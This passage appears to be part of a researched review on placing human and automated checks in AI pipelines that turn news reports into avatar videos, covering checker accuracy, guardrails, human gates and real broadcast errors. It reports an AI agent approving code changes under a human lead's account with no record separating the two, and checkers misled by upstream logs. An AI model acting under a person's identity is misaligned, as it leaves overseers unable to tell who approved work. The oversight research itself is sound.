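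Explaining the machine's output does not reliably stop people from over-relying on it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task from scratch. By that standard, a paragraph on why a bed figure is plausible would do little to help the editor. A link to the sentence in the agency report containing "14 hospital beds" would let her check the figure in seconds.

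Another approach is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, this has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But it cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such methods failed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people make better decisions with the stricter versions but find them harder to use.

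A news editor could write down the number of beds, the two names and the charge from the agency report before opening the script. This would take perhaps 20 seconds per bulletin, or about half an hour a day. Nobody appears to have tested whether editors would keep this up over 100 bulletins, so a site might use it only for crime reports.

### Automated checks of text

A checker performs badly without the source. Iwamoto and colleagues planted wrong words and numbers in Nikkei articles and asked GPT-5.4 to mark them without any reference material. It found 38.8% of the wrong words (recall, or the catch rate), and 78.7% of the words it marked were wrong (precision). The combined F1 score, which is high only when both are high, was 52%.

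F1 fell to 16.9% on 147 real errors from the published corrections. These errors had already got past Nikkei's editors, so they were probably harder than average, but they are also closer to the errors a final automated check would need to catch in a newsroom. The model did best when something else in the article contradicted the error, and much worse when it needed outside knowledge. This is a strong reason to give a checker the agency report, as the experiments on chains of language models also suggested.

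Long academic papers contain more internal evidence, and checkers find more errors in them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through general-purpose models and two commercial review services. GPT-5.5 caught the most, 71, and the weakest system caught 30. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, or four cents for each error it caught. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, so an author would have had about 50 to read per paper.

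*To Err Is Human* (2025) measured how many errors a checker of AI research papers caught and how often it flagged errors wrongly. The checker caught 60% of 90 planted errors overall, and 56% of those in ordinary prose. In a separate set of 60 papers, it flagged 316 possible errors, of which human researchers confirmed 263, leaving 53 wrong flags, or slightly less than one per paper. A 150-word script has far fewer sentences to flag by mistake, but a site would still have to measure the rate on its own scripts.

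Together, the systems caught 93 of Litvak's 100 errors. The seven they all missed were deletions, such as a missing statement that a paper had reported every measure it used. Supplying the original may not fully solve this, because models in AbsenceBench, an earlier test that Litvak cites, were bad at identifying deleted passages even when given both versions. A checker for news scripts could instead work from a list of points the script must include, so that it answers a yes-or-no question about each point rather than searching for something missing.

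### Automated checks of pictures and video

A vision-language model accepts both pictures and text, so a site can ask it whether a chart matches the script or a caption suits a photograph. *Blind Frames, Broken Stories* (2026) tests such models in a pipeline that turns academic papers into videos of 45 to 75 seconds. The pipeline checks each scientific figure before animating it. The researchers planted errors in 70 figures under controlled conditions and tested five models: DeepSeek-VL2, Qwen3.6-VL, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1. They tried prompts that asked for a direct answer and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting).

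In the worst cases, models missed 86% of the planted errors and rejected 86% of the correct figures. These rates may come from different models, since a model that rejects nearly everything will miss very few errors. Either rate would make a checkpoint almost useless. If 90 of a day's 100 bulletins were sound, a checker with the worst false-alarm rate would reject about 77 of those 90.

The paper names three recurring failures, and other studies help to show what each involves.

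"Knowledge Contamination" suggests that a model judges a figure by prior knowledge or expectations instead of by what the figure shows. In a related example from *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred the label "Academic Funding" in a chart and asked GPT-5.2 about the blurred area. It answered "Customer Support", a category that wasn't in the chart. In news, a model might approve a photograph of the health board's previous chair because its training data connects her with the job.

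"Spatial Insensitivity" is a weakness in catching errors in how things are arranged. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows a real diagram in which an arrow leads from a photograph to a part of the system that, according to the caption, handles text. Everything in the diagram belongs there, and only the connection is wrong. A caption about fraud under the wrong person's face is the same kind of error, so this weakness can let through one of the most harmful mistakes a bulletin can contain.

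The "Chain-of-Thought Paradox" is presumably that step-by-step reasoning doesn't improve answers, or even makes them worse. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in newer models. More reasoning generally made them worse at choosing the better of two outputs, although it helped them score written answers one at a time. The researchers couldn't determine why because they had no access to the models' reasoning.

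Khan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 on more than 4,000 planted errors in written answers and generated pictures. When the models scored a picture on its own, they missed 32% to 56% of the errors, depending on the model and the instructions. They missed 22% to 30% when they also had a correct picture for reference, and 18% to 36% when they had to choose between the correct picture and the flawed one. Errors of physics and common sense were the hardest to find both when the models scored a picture on its own and when they chose between two.

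A site rarely has a correct version of a new video for comparison, but it may have an approved photograph of each person in the story to use as a reference. However, when the two pictures differed only in harmless ways, the models usually still chose one over the other, so a checker that works by comparison may reject good footage just because it is different.

Telling the model exactly what to check seems to matter even more. Zhang and colleagues gave six models 31 complete research papers, each with a known contradiction between a figure and the text, and asked for a review without mentioning any error. Of 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure, but the researchers scored only 3.3% as identifying the contradiction. In a second run, naming the figure without saying anything was wrong raised the rate from 4.3% to 20.4%. A general instruction to look for inconsistencies didn't help.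 When the model had to choose which figures to check, the rate was only 4.8%.

The scoring was lenient: two authors rechecked 19 successes and confirmed only ten. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the rates themselves. An instruction such as "check this video for errors" resembles the condition in which models did worst. A more useful one would be "read the name in the caption at 0:42 and say whether it matches the person in this photograph". But whoever writes that instruction has to know in advance that captions and faces might not match.

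Models can give biased answers even to specific questions. *MuSciClaims* (2025) tested whether models could judge if a scientific figure supports a particular claim, and the models tended to say that it did. At a checkpoint, this bias is more dangerous than the opposite one, because a false approval lets the error through, while a false alarm takes some of the editor's time.

### Sending only doubtful items to the editor

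An automated checker can also score each bulletin for how likely it is to contain an error, and the editor then reviews those above a threshold. A lower threshold sends her more of the errors but also more false alarms.

Suppose ten of the day's 100 bulletins contain an error. The program catches 60% of the errors, like the checker in *To Err Is Human*, and wrongly flags 10% (an invented figure) of the sound bulletins. It sends the editor six bulletins with errors and nine without. She now has 20 minutes for each instead of three. If the extra time raises her catch rate from 70% to 90%, she catches 5.4 errors on average, fewer than the seven she would catch by reviewing all 100 quickly. Even a perfect editor would catch only six, because the other four never reach her.

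The whole arrangement can therefore catch no larger a share of the errors than the program does. In this example, flagging catches more errors than full review only if the program catches more than 78% of them (0.70/0.90). The editor could also spend ten minutes on each of the 15 flagged bulletins and use the remaining 150 minutes to read the script and agency report for 64 of the other 85.

A checker may catch fewer of a pipeline's own errors than its test results suggest. If the same model writes the script and checks it, the misunderstanding that caused an error can also keep the model from noticing it. *DeepPresenter* (2026), which describes a system for making slides, explains that a model judging its work in the same session tends to justify what it has already done and accept flawed output. The system therefore uses a separate critic that starts without that history.

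A separate critic can still miss the same errors. In Litvak's results, seven in 100 errors got past all 11 systems. If the systems had missed errors independently, about one in 6,500 would have. Using several models did help, since the best one alone missed 29 in 100, but a site can't predict how many errors will get through by multiplying the models' miss rates together.

Relying on a model to flag its own uncertain outputs is also risky. When Oamen and colleagues hid parts of a chart that nobody could have worked out from the rest, GPT-5.2 invented the missing content in 96% of cases. In 71% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which described charts almost as well, responded that the content could not be determined. A system that forwards only the cases a model flags as uncertain would work far better with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with GPT-5.2, and an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the difference.

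One checker can pass its mistakes to the next. In *Don't Read the Log*, Xu (2026) studied 109 generated clips in which a person was supposed to do two things, such as pick up a mug and then drink from it. In 59 of the clips, the second action was missing. Three models that anyone can download wrongly accepted 7% to 19% of these 59 clips when they saw only the frames, and 78% to 90% when they also saw a log in which everything was marked as successful. Telling them to ignore the log helped only partly. GPT-5.4-mini's rate rose only from 12% to 14% with the log, and the log did not affect GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5 in smaller samples.

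Xu then simulated a common arrangement in which a cheap checker goes first and a stronger model makes the final decision. With a log that contained only the plan and a success message, the stronger model accepted 25% of the failed clips. When the log also contained the cheap checker's verdicts, the stronger model mostly repeated them instead of judging independently, and accepted 69%.

Xu addresses this by showing a checker only the evidence that can settle the question, so a model checking for a visible action receives only the frames. This cut the stronger model's false approvals to 8%. The same rule might help the editor, since a green tick next to a bulletin could influence her much as the supposed AI suggestions influenced the radiologists. The site could show her the photograph, the caption and the agency report first, and reveal the program's verdict only after she has recorded her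 own.

A site that uses flagging also needs to check some of the bulletins the program passed, because otherwise it learns about errors the program missed only from complaints. In the example, four of the 85 unflagged bulletins contain an error, so a random sample of ten would include at least one of them on about 40% of days. Over five working days, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 92%, provided the editor recognises the error when she sees it.

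## Experiments that put human checkpoints inside AI pipelines

A reviewer who catches errors in a test may still improve a real pipeline's output very little, because they may correct the errors badly or the next model may undo the corrections. A few researchers have therefore put people inside working pipelines and measured the output. These pipelines write résumés, economics papers and short stories, so the results apply more to the script stage of a video than to the voice or the avatar.

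### A résumé pipeline with a guardrail or a reviewer

The trial closest to the script stage comes from hiring. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) tested a pipeline in which a language model tailors a résumé to a job advertisement, writes interview questions from the new résumé, and gives feedback on the candidate's answers. If the model invents a certificate, the candidate may face an interview question about it.

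The trial used ten fictional résumés, each paired with two job advertisements. A claim sheet listed every fact in each résumé, and another list named plausible things the candidate lacked, such as a particular certificate. Each advertisement contained a trap, a requirement that the candidate didn't meet. Takano ran every pair three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 180 runs, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

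In 60 runs, the pipeline used its original prompt without human review. Another 60 added a guardrail to the prompt, instructing the model not to add unsupported facts, drop limiting words, present experience in one field as experience in another, or cover up gaps. The last 60 used the original prompt but paused for human review after the résumé and again after the interview questions. The reviewer checked the text against the claim sheet in a fixed order, from numbers and credentials to the job's requirements, and could restore facts but not improve the writing. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from another company, then counted the unsupported claims in each résumé. In a check of 20 résumés, it correctly identified whether there were any unsupported claims in 18.

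The guardrail, a few lines of instruction that cost almost nothing to run, did at least as well at reducing unsupported claims as a human reviewer with a list of the true facts. Without either measure, the pipeline produced an average of 6.80 unsupported claims per résumé. With the guardrail it produced 0.92, a fall of 86%. In the runs with a reviewer, the average fell by 59%, from 6.88 before review to 2.82 after it. The share of résumés with at least one unsupported claim was 96.7% with neither measure, 50.0% with the guardrail and 75.0% after human review, but the difference between the guardrail and human review was not statistically significant.

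What the reviewer caught depended heavily on the kind of claim. The last column below adds an invented equivalent from the health board bulletin.

| Kind of unsupported claim | Before review | After review | Removed | Equivalent in a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity | 6 | 0 | 100% | A spokesperson who doesn't exist |
| Something on the list of what the candidate lacked | 47 | 14 | 70.2% | A previous conviction Reid doesn't have |
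| Existing fact altered | 94 | 34 | 63.8% | Forty beds instead of 14 |
| Limiting word dropped | 22 | 10 | 54.5% | "Fraudster Tom Reid" |
| Plausible new claim | 244 | 111 | 54.5% | "The closures follow months of protests" |

The reviewer found every invented identity, but those were the easiest errors to see because the original résumés deliberately had no names. The reviewer missed almost half the cases where limiting words had been dropped. In a crime report, dropping "charged with" could do more damage than inventing a spokesperson.

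Human review did best on the traps. Before review, 47% of the résumés implied that the candidate met the trap requirement. Afterward, one in 57 (1.8%) did, compared with 5.3% under the guardrail. Takano attributes this to the last step of the protocol, which made the reviewer go through the job's requirements one by one. The automated checkers in the last section also did better with a precise question than with a general request to find errors. The guardrail stopped the model from inventing any listed item that the advertisement hadn't asked for, while the reviewer left about one such item for every five résumés.

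This makes combining the two attractive, but Takano has not tested a combination. If a reviewer removed the usual 59% of the claims that got past the guardrail, about 0.4 per résumé would remain. That may be optimistic, because the errors left after a guardrail could be subtler than average and would be rarer. Takano also suggests the guardrail would cut the reviewer's burden by 86%. It would cut the number of corrections by about that much, but the reviewer would still have to read every résumé in full.

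The trial's main weakness is that its only reviewer was Takano, who presumably knew what traps to expect. Even so, three of the 120 checkpoints went wrong because Takano passed two without editing them and skipped another. The published results cover only the résumé stage, so they don't show whether the second checkpoint was worth having. They also omit how long each review took, so readers can't estimate errors caught per minute. The problem doesn't seem to be disappearing as models improve. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, invented no identities in 20 unguarded runs, but 18 of the résumés still contained unsupported claims, and the average across all 20 was 4.65 claims per résumé.

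The worked example on inspection assumed that a script reviewer catches 80% of errors. If the reviewer caught only 59%, script review alone would cost $6.55 per video instead of $5.50, and the final check alone would be clearly cheaper, at $5.11. Doing both would still be cheapest, at about $4.30.

### Three gates in a research pipeline

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), a different team from the one behind PaperTalker, ran a larger trial in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*. In their pipeline for economic research, language-model agents propose a question, choose a method, analyse a dataset and write a paper. One version ran without interruption. The other stopped at three gates, where a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. The gated version also used fixed, deterministic code to prepare the data and run the statistics,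 whereas the language model in the uninterrupted version wrote new code each time.

The trial had 280 runs, of which 200 compared the uninterrupted and gated versions on four datasets. Three experts judged whether each study was feasible, whether its method could support its causal claims, and whether its text matched its results. They found critical failures in 72% of the uninterrupted runs and 16% of the gated ones. Fabrication, including made-up references, was the main failure in 21 uninterrupted runs and three gated ones.

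The comparison depends heavily on how failure is defined. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the person at a gate refused to publish a flawed study, because the flaw had gone no further. They don't report how many runs ended this way, but their other figures suggest that many did. The experts rejected the method in 35 of the 100 gated runs, yet only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 runs therefore had a serious flaw but didn't count as failures, presumably because someone had stopped them. If those runs counted too, the comparison would be 72% against at least 35%.

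For a publisher, 16% is the better measure of what would reach the audience, and 35% is the better measure of how often the pipeline failed to make something usable. A research team can abandon a weak study, but a news site that abandons a third of its bulletins has to replace them, so its editor would feel more pressure to let doubtful ones through. The experts were also not supposed to know which version they were judging, but the coding weakens this blinding because a record that ends with a person refusing publication could only have come from the gated version.

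The gains were largest for the least familiar data. On a population register from Qing-dynasty China, which almost no published medical research mentions, failures fell from 88% to 16%. On the other three datasets, they fell from 64–72% to 12–20%. This fits the idea that people contribute most when the model's training is of little help, although only one dataset was truly obscure. Local news might be similar, since a model's training can't have covered Monday's health board meeting.

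The remaining 80 runs tested the gates and the fixed code separately, on two of the datasets. Each cell in the table shows what share of its 20 runs failed.

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Code written by the language model | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Gates alone lowered the failure rate from 70% to 45%, and fixed code alone lowered it to 35%. Adding gates to fixed code lowered it further, to 20%. The gates therefore account for 15 to 25 percentage points of the 50-point difference between the worst version and the best. The headline fall from 72% to 16% should not be credited to human oversight alone. The samples are also small, and a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test) gives p-values of about 0.20 for the gates without fixed code and 0.48 with it, so chance could have produced either difference.

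In these results, gates reduced the failure rate by more percentage points without fixed code than with it. This weighs against Zhu and colleagues' tentative view that the results show the two strengthening each other. A simpler reading is that they worked independently. Gates alone left 64% of the failures, and fixed code alone left 50%. If each had the same proportional effect when combined, 22.5% of runs would fail, close to the 20% observed.

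The trial switched all three gates on or off together. It is therefore evidence that the set was useful, but it can't show whether the gate on the research question helped more than the one before publication.

### A formula for dividing attention

Zhu and colleagues also offer a formula for how much oversight a stage needs at its own gate. They assume a person has one unit of effort for each stage, and spends a share λ at the gate and the rest on general oversight of the whole workflow. In a newsroom, the gate might be the editor's review of the script, and general oversight might mean watching for patterns in past errors and improving the pipeline's instructions.

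They model the quality of a stage's output as

Q = Q₀ × exp(ψ_Z(1 − λ)) × exp(−χ n e^(−ψ_A λ)).

Q₀ is the quality of the stage's output before general oversight raises it and coordination lowers it. ψ_Z is the productivity of general oversight, and ψ_A is the productivity of the gate. The model generates n candidate outputs at the stage, such as three draft scripts, and χ is higher when the candidates are more alike in quality. The last factor is a penalty for coordinating those candidates, which effort at the gate reduces.

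To find the best split, take the logarithm of Q and consider moving a little effort from general oversight to the gate. The move costs ψ_Z, however much effort the gate already has. It gains χ n ψ_A e^(−ψ_A λ), which shrinks as the gate gets more attention. The best split is where the gain has fallen to the level of the cost:

λ* = (1/ψ_A) × ln(χ n ψ_A / ψ_Z).

For example, if χ = 2, n = 3, ψ_A = 3 and ψ_Z = 2, the fraction inside the logarithm is 9 and λ* is about 0.73, so the gate should get about 73% of the effort. If the model writes one script instead of three, the gate's share drops to 37%. If general oversight is also three times as productive, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so under the formula there should be no gate.

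More generally, the formula assigns no effort to the gate whenever χ n ψ_A is no greater than ψ_Z, because even the first minute there would do no more good than a minute of general oversight. Like Deming's rule, this sets a threshold, but above it the formula usually assigns only part of the effort to the gate.

An editor could not use the formula to divide five hours among the script, the voice and the finished video, because it measures effort in a different unit at each stage. It also leaves out how much harm an error does and how easy it is to see at each stage. Under the formula, a gate should get more attention when the candidates are more alike, because the coordination penalty is assumed to rise with χ. This is odd, since a predictable model would seem to need less watching. Nobody appears to have measured ψ_A, ψ_Z or χ in a working pipeline, and the 280 runs did not test the formula.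 Its most useful idea for a publisher is that time spent at a gate could be used elsewhere. An hour spent fixing the cause of a recurring error may prevent more errors than the same hour at the gate would catch.

### Whether an approval shows that anyone checked

In both trials, someone was supposed to make a real decision at each checkpoint, but some systems require much less. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a research prototype that helps people write systematic literature reviews. It has three mandatory checkpoints, for the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report, and stops at each until the researcher confirms it. A single confirmation is enough, even if the researcher hasn't read anything.

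After 63 people had used the system for about 15 minutes, the researchers asked how much they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. On a five-point scale, 35% chose 4 or 5 and 30% chose 1 or 2. People who trusted it more also tended to expect it to save more time, though the correlation was weak (0.30).

The researchers recorded opinions, not behaviour, so their results don't show that anyone clicked through without reading. Some participants may also have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the mandatory ones. But the finding is a good reason not to treat a confirmation as evidence of checking, because a careful reader and a trusting one would leave the same record. Islam and colleagues suggest saving more demanding checks, such as opening a cited source or confirming particular claims, for the stages where an error would do the most harm. For a crime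 bulletin, the site could require the editor to type the charge and the name of the accused from the agency report before the approve button works.

An approval may not come from a person. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of a small London software company where every change to the main code needed approval from someone other than its author. Over about two weeks, 263 changes met this requirement. For 71 of them, an AI agent submitted the only approval, using Manji's account as the company's technical lead. Some of these approvals relayed Manji's decisions and others were the agent's own, but the platform recorded them all as ordinary approvals by Manji, and no record distinguishes the two. A news site whose software agents can use an editor's login could have the same problem.

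Reviewers may also change as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the share they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects declined. The reviewers may have become less careful, or the agents' code may have improved enough to need fewer comments. The study can't settle which, because it had no direct measure of the code's quality.

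Some measures give better evidence that reviewers are checking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject something, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also recommends planting incorrect proposals in the queue and blocking them before they take effect. Approval times can mislead, because the reviewers Yu and colleagues studied took longer to respond as they became more approving, with the median rising from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of that time was probably spent in a queue. A site should instead measure how long the script was open on the editor's screen, though even that won't show whether she was reading it. Planted errors are more convincing evidence, since an editor who catches them must have looked at the script.

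### Moving the person to another stage

A few experiments have varied where people take part. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing placement. Its chain plans a short story, writes it, and then reviews and revises it twice. In each of four versions, a person took over one role (planner, writer, reviewer or reviser) while GPT-4 Turbo did the rest.

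These experiments measured creativity and diversity, not errors. Diversity was how much stories written from the same prompt differed, with 0 for identical stories. It was about 0.19 when AI did everything. Human revisers raised it to about 0.40 and human planners to 0.36, but human reviewers only to 0.21. The reviewers could comment on the text but not change it, and the model that revised the story next didn't have to follow their advice. When humans wrote the stories, the AI revisions that followed made them more alike, which removed much of the diversity the writers had added.

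This suggests that publishers should let reviewers change or stop the work at a checkpoint, and that a correction is safest when no model rewrites the text afterward. It is still unclear where checks should go, because errors may behave differently from originality. The amount of human work also varied with its position, since people filled the reviewing and revising roles twice in each chain and the other roles once.

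He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) measured accuracy in *Plan-Then-Execute*, in which 248 people used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and setting alarms. Depending on their group, people could edit the assistant's plan, supervise its actions one by one, do both, or do neither.

Average accuracy hardly depended on whether or where people intervened. The assistant completed 54% of tasks correctly without help, 53% when people supervised its actions, 47% when they edited the plan and 56% when they did both, and none of these averages differed significantly. The effects varied by task, however. In the travel task, the plan was sound but the assistant tended to pick the wrong itinerary, and supervising its actions raised accuracy from 6% to 23%. In a currency task, the plan wrongly combined two transactions, and only people who could edit the plan got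 a correct result. In the alarm task, the plan was already good, and editing it lowered accuracy from 95% to 75% when the assistant then acted alone.

People therefore improved the output when they worked at the faulty stage and made it worse when there was nothing to fix. An editor who can rewrite a correct script can also introduce an error. Takano limited this risk by allowing the reviewer only to restore facts, but one résumé that had been clean before review still contained an unsupported claim afterward. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and the participants were crowd workers, so the effects may differ in size for professional editors using current models.

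Human steering may also add little when a pipeline already works. *PaperClaw* (2026) compares research papers that a system wrote alone with ones that a person guided at every gate, and both scored 7.0 overall. A separate automated draft that had stalled without producing results scored 3.0, which suggests that people mainly help the weakest runs. The comparison was small and the papers covered different topics, so this is only weak evidence that reviewers should concentrate on runs that seem to have gone wrong.

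In an automated experiment, checks during the process let far fewer errors through than a single check at the end. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in a chain of four agents that turns company filings into a written analysis. A program compared the figures in the text with the correct ones. The final report contained 60.7% of the errors with no checks, 58.4% with one check at the end, and 16.2% with a check at each of the three handovers.

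This comparison makes final checks look worse than they are. The program at the end could detect errors but not correct them, while the earlier checks passed their corrections on to the next agent. The experiment also compared three earlier checks with a single final one. Singh and Pawar planted every error right after the first agent had finished, so the first handover was bound to be the best place to look. The check there caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. An early check could not have caught errors that arose in the last stage.

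Their more useful result for placing checkpoints is that the same errors became harder to find as the text changed. GPT-4o, working without the filings, spotted 72.0% of the planted errors in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the last agent's. The detection rate of the comparison program, which had the correct figures, fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. By the end, a wrong cost might appear only as a percentage increase calculated from it. This supports the worked example's assumption that a reviewer catches fewer script errors in the finished video (60%) than in the script (80%), at least for pipelines that rework the text several times.

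### What carries over to script, voice and avatar chains

The results apply most directly to the script. Like the résumé model, a script model rewrites a source document to meet someone else's wishes, which can lead to factual errors. A job advertisement that asks for a certificate makes the résumé model more likely to invent one, and an instruction to open with something gripping might have the same effect on a crime report. The rate of 6.80 unsupported claims probably overstates the rate for news, because résumés are written to make someone look good. The finding that conspicuous inventions are easier to catch than missing qualifications seems more likely to carry over.

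A site can copy the guardrail almost word for word. It can also use the equivalent of fixed code, a program that copies names, figures and charges from the approved text into the captions so that no model has to write them again. This would not prevent a caption from appearing over the wrong face.

None of these trials included a voice or an avatar, and catch rates for résumés can't predict how often an editor would notice a mispronounced name in a recording. The decline that Singh and Pawar measured may also stop after the script, because speech and avatar models mostly leave the words unchanged.

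The trap audit may well work at every stage, since its success depended on giving the reviewer a specific question. At the voice stage, the question could be whether each name matches a recorded pronunciation, and in the finished video, whether each caption belongs to the person on screen. Nobody has tried this in a video pipeline.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of placement would change only the stage at which the reviewers work and keep the reviewers, the pipeline and the paid hours the same. No study found so far has done this for a script-to-video chain.

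Researchers could run several hundred agency reports through one pipeline and plant each kind of error where it arises in practice. They could change a figure in the script before it goes to the speech model, so that the mistake carries through every later stage. They could also respell a name in the text the speech model receives to create a mispronunciation, or swap two photographs before compositing to create a combination error. They would also need to count the errors the pipeline makes by itself.

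Reviewers would then work under five plans in random order: all their time on scripts, all on recordings, all on presenter clips, all on finished videos, or half on scripts and half on finished videos. A sixth set of bulletins would get no review. Every reviewer would have the agency report, the same power to correct or reject, and the same total time, including time spent reading the report and making corrections. If total time varied, the script plan would seem efficient only because scripts are quick to read.

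Assessors who don't know which plan produced a bulletin would compare its final version with the agency report. They would record the type and seriousness of each missed error, along with false alarms, the amount of rework, and any errors the reviewers added. They would count rejected bulletins separately.

The results should give a catch rate for each kind of error under each plan, as well as a total. The total depends on the mix of errors the researchers choose to plant. If most of them are wrong figures in scripts, script review will do best, much as the first handover did for Singh and Pawar. With separate rates, a publisher could apply the results to the errors its own pipeline makes.

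Such an experiment would take many hours of reviewing. To distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 60% reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level), each plan needs about 360 errors. If one bulletin in ten contains an error, that means about 3,600 bulletins per plan, or 180 hours of reviewing at three minutes each. Planting errors in half the bulletins would reduce this to about 36 hours, but reviewers who meet an error every few minutes stay more alert than an editor who meets one every half hour. Differences between reviewers would increase the number of bulletins needed, so the researchers would need several reviewers, each working under every plan.

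A news site could run a smaller version during normal work. Each morning it would randomly choose whether the editor spends her five hours on scripts, finished videos or a mixture of both. After her review, a second person who doesn't know which plan was chosen would check a random 20 of the day's bulletins against their agency reports before publication. If one bulletin in ten still contained an error, this check would find about two errors a day. After three months of weekdays, the site would have around 40 missed errors for each plan, enough to detect a large difference between the plans but not a small one.

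## What happened in published AI programmes

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest evidence about whole pipelines comes from published AI programmes. For several of these, the publishers and the press have disclosed enough to show how the stages fitted together, what people checked and roughly where the errors began. The details come mostly from the companies themselves and from staff who spoke to reporters, so we often have to infer which stage introduced an error.

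### A day of synthetic news

The best-documented case is Mirage News Network, a news channel that the New York video company Mirage streamed on X for 24 hours in the summer of 2026. According to Mirage, Anthropic's Claude directed the broadcast, which ran on a single machine and cost about $50,000 in tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. Four invented anchors presented more than 100 original segments and interviewed AI versions of real guests.

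Mirage licensed footage and reports from a global newswire and did no reporting of its own. It built the scripts around the footage, matching each line to a shot list. Speech models voiced the scripts, and the company's Avatar X model animated the anchors and guests. A rendering engine then added tickers, quote cards and other graphics, and FFmpeg sent out the finished segments as a chain of playlists.

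Konrad (2026) reports in *I Went On An AI Show* that every guest, including Konrad, approved an interview script that Mirage had generated. The company's staff also reviewed draft scripts and were surprised by the number of errors. Before a segment aired, software checked the video for frozen frames, audio out of sync with the picture, speech that ended at the wrong time, and material that Mirage had no right to use. The software did not compare names or claims with the newswire report.

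Two factual errors aired. One segment captioned a woman at a protest as the President of the United States, and another called a retired shepherd turned astronomer by someone else's name.

The two accounts don't support the conclusion that the caption was a compositing error, although it looks like one. Mirage's chief executive, Gaurav Misra, told Konrad that staff had corrected all but two of the errors they were looking for in the draft scripts, and that those two led to the later corrections. Taken literally, his statement means both errors were in the scripts before any model rendered them. The shot list makes that plausible, because a script that assigns footage to each line can already contain a wrong pairing. Still, Konrad was paraphrasing, and neither account explains how the caption ended up on that picture.

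If the pairing was already wrong in the script, an editor could have caught it before the avatar stage. The footage came from the newswire and existed before the script, so an editor could have opened each clip beside its line in the shot list and checked who was in it. Reading the script alone might not have been enough, since a caption naming the president looks normal until the reader sees the woman in the clip. Checking clips this early works for licensed footage but not for footage that a model has yet to generate. The astronomer's name was easier to check, because an editor only had to compare the script with the newswire report.

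Mirage's reviewers evidently caught a lot, but their catch rate is unknown because the company hasn't published the number of errors in the drafts.

Mirage corrected the two errors on X within the hour. However, the average viewer watched for only about a minute, so most people who saw the wrong caption had probably left before the correction appeared.

More checking would have been cheap compared with generation. The tokens cost about $35 per minute of airtime. Paying one person $30 an hour to watch all 24 hours would have cost $720, or 1.4% of the token bill. That viewer would very likely have noticed the false president, but would have needed the newswire report to notice that the astronomer's name was wrong. Mirage says it can make its avatars 10 to 15 times cheaper. If the whole bill fell to a tenth, watching everything once would cost about 14% as much as generating it.

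### Errors made with the source at hand

The experiments on chains of language models suggested that a model makes fewer errors when it has the source. Two products from late 2025 had the source and still put false statements in their scripts.

Amazon's Video Recaps summarise a past season of a television series for people about to watch the next one. According to Amazon's description, its AI analyses the season's main plot points and characters, then selects clips and pairs them with sound effects, dialogue and music. An AI-generated narration connects these. The description doesn't mention anyone reviewing the result.

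GamesRadar+ watched the recap of the first season of "Fallout", a series set after a nuclear war, and confirmed that it contained at least two errors. The narration placed the flashbacks in the 1950s, although they take place in 2077 in a world that looks like the 1950s. In the season's last episode, one character invites another to help him find someone, but the recap presented this as a threat to join or die.

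Both errors were in the words of the narration, so they began at the script stage or in the analysis before it. The wrong date may well have come from the pictures. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says the company's earlier text recaps combine an analysis of video segments with subtitles or dialogue to describe events, places and times. If Video Recaps work similarly, a model may have judged the date by the clothes and furniture, and the mistake would then have carried over into the narration. The text recaps also have a guardrail, but it is meant to keep out spoilers and would not necessarily catch a factual error.

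Someone who knew the series could have caught both errors by reading the narration, before the system had selected or joined any clips. Tangermann's *Amazon Deletes AI-Generated Recap of “Fallout” Season 1* quotes a remark that one person watching the video to the end would have been enough. That is probably true of a fan, but a reviewer who had never seen the series would have believed the 1950s date because the pictures seemed to match it.

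Viewers found the errors. One described both on X on November 24, 2025, and Amazon withdrew the recap on December 12, according to TheWrap's *Amazon Puts Error-Riddled AI ‘Fallout’ Recap Back in the Vault*. The new season began on December 17, so the errors were online for at least 18 days when people were most likely to want a recap.

*The Washington Post*'s app offers Your Personal Podcast, which assembles a different audio briefing for each listener from the paper's own articles. Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product, describes the steps in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (Chappell, 2025). One language model turns an article into a short script, and another checks that script for accuracy. The system then joins the scripts together, and a synthetic voice reads the result.

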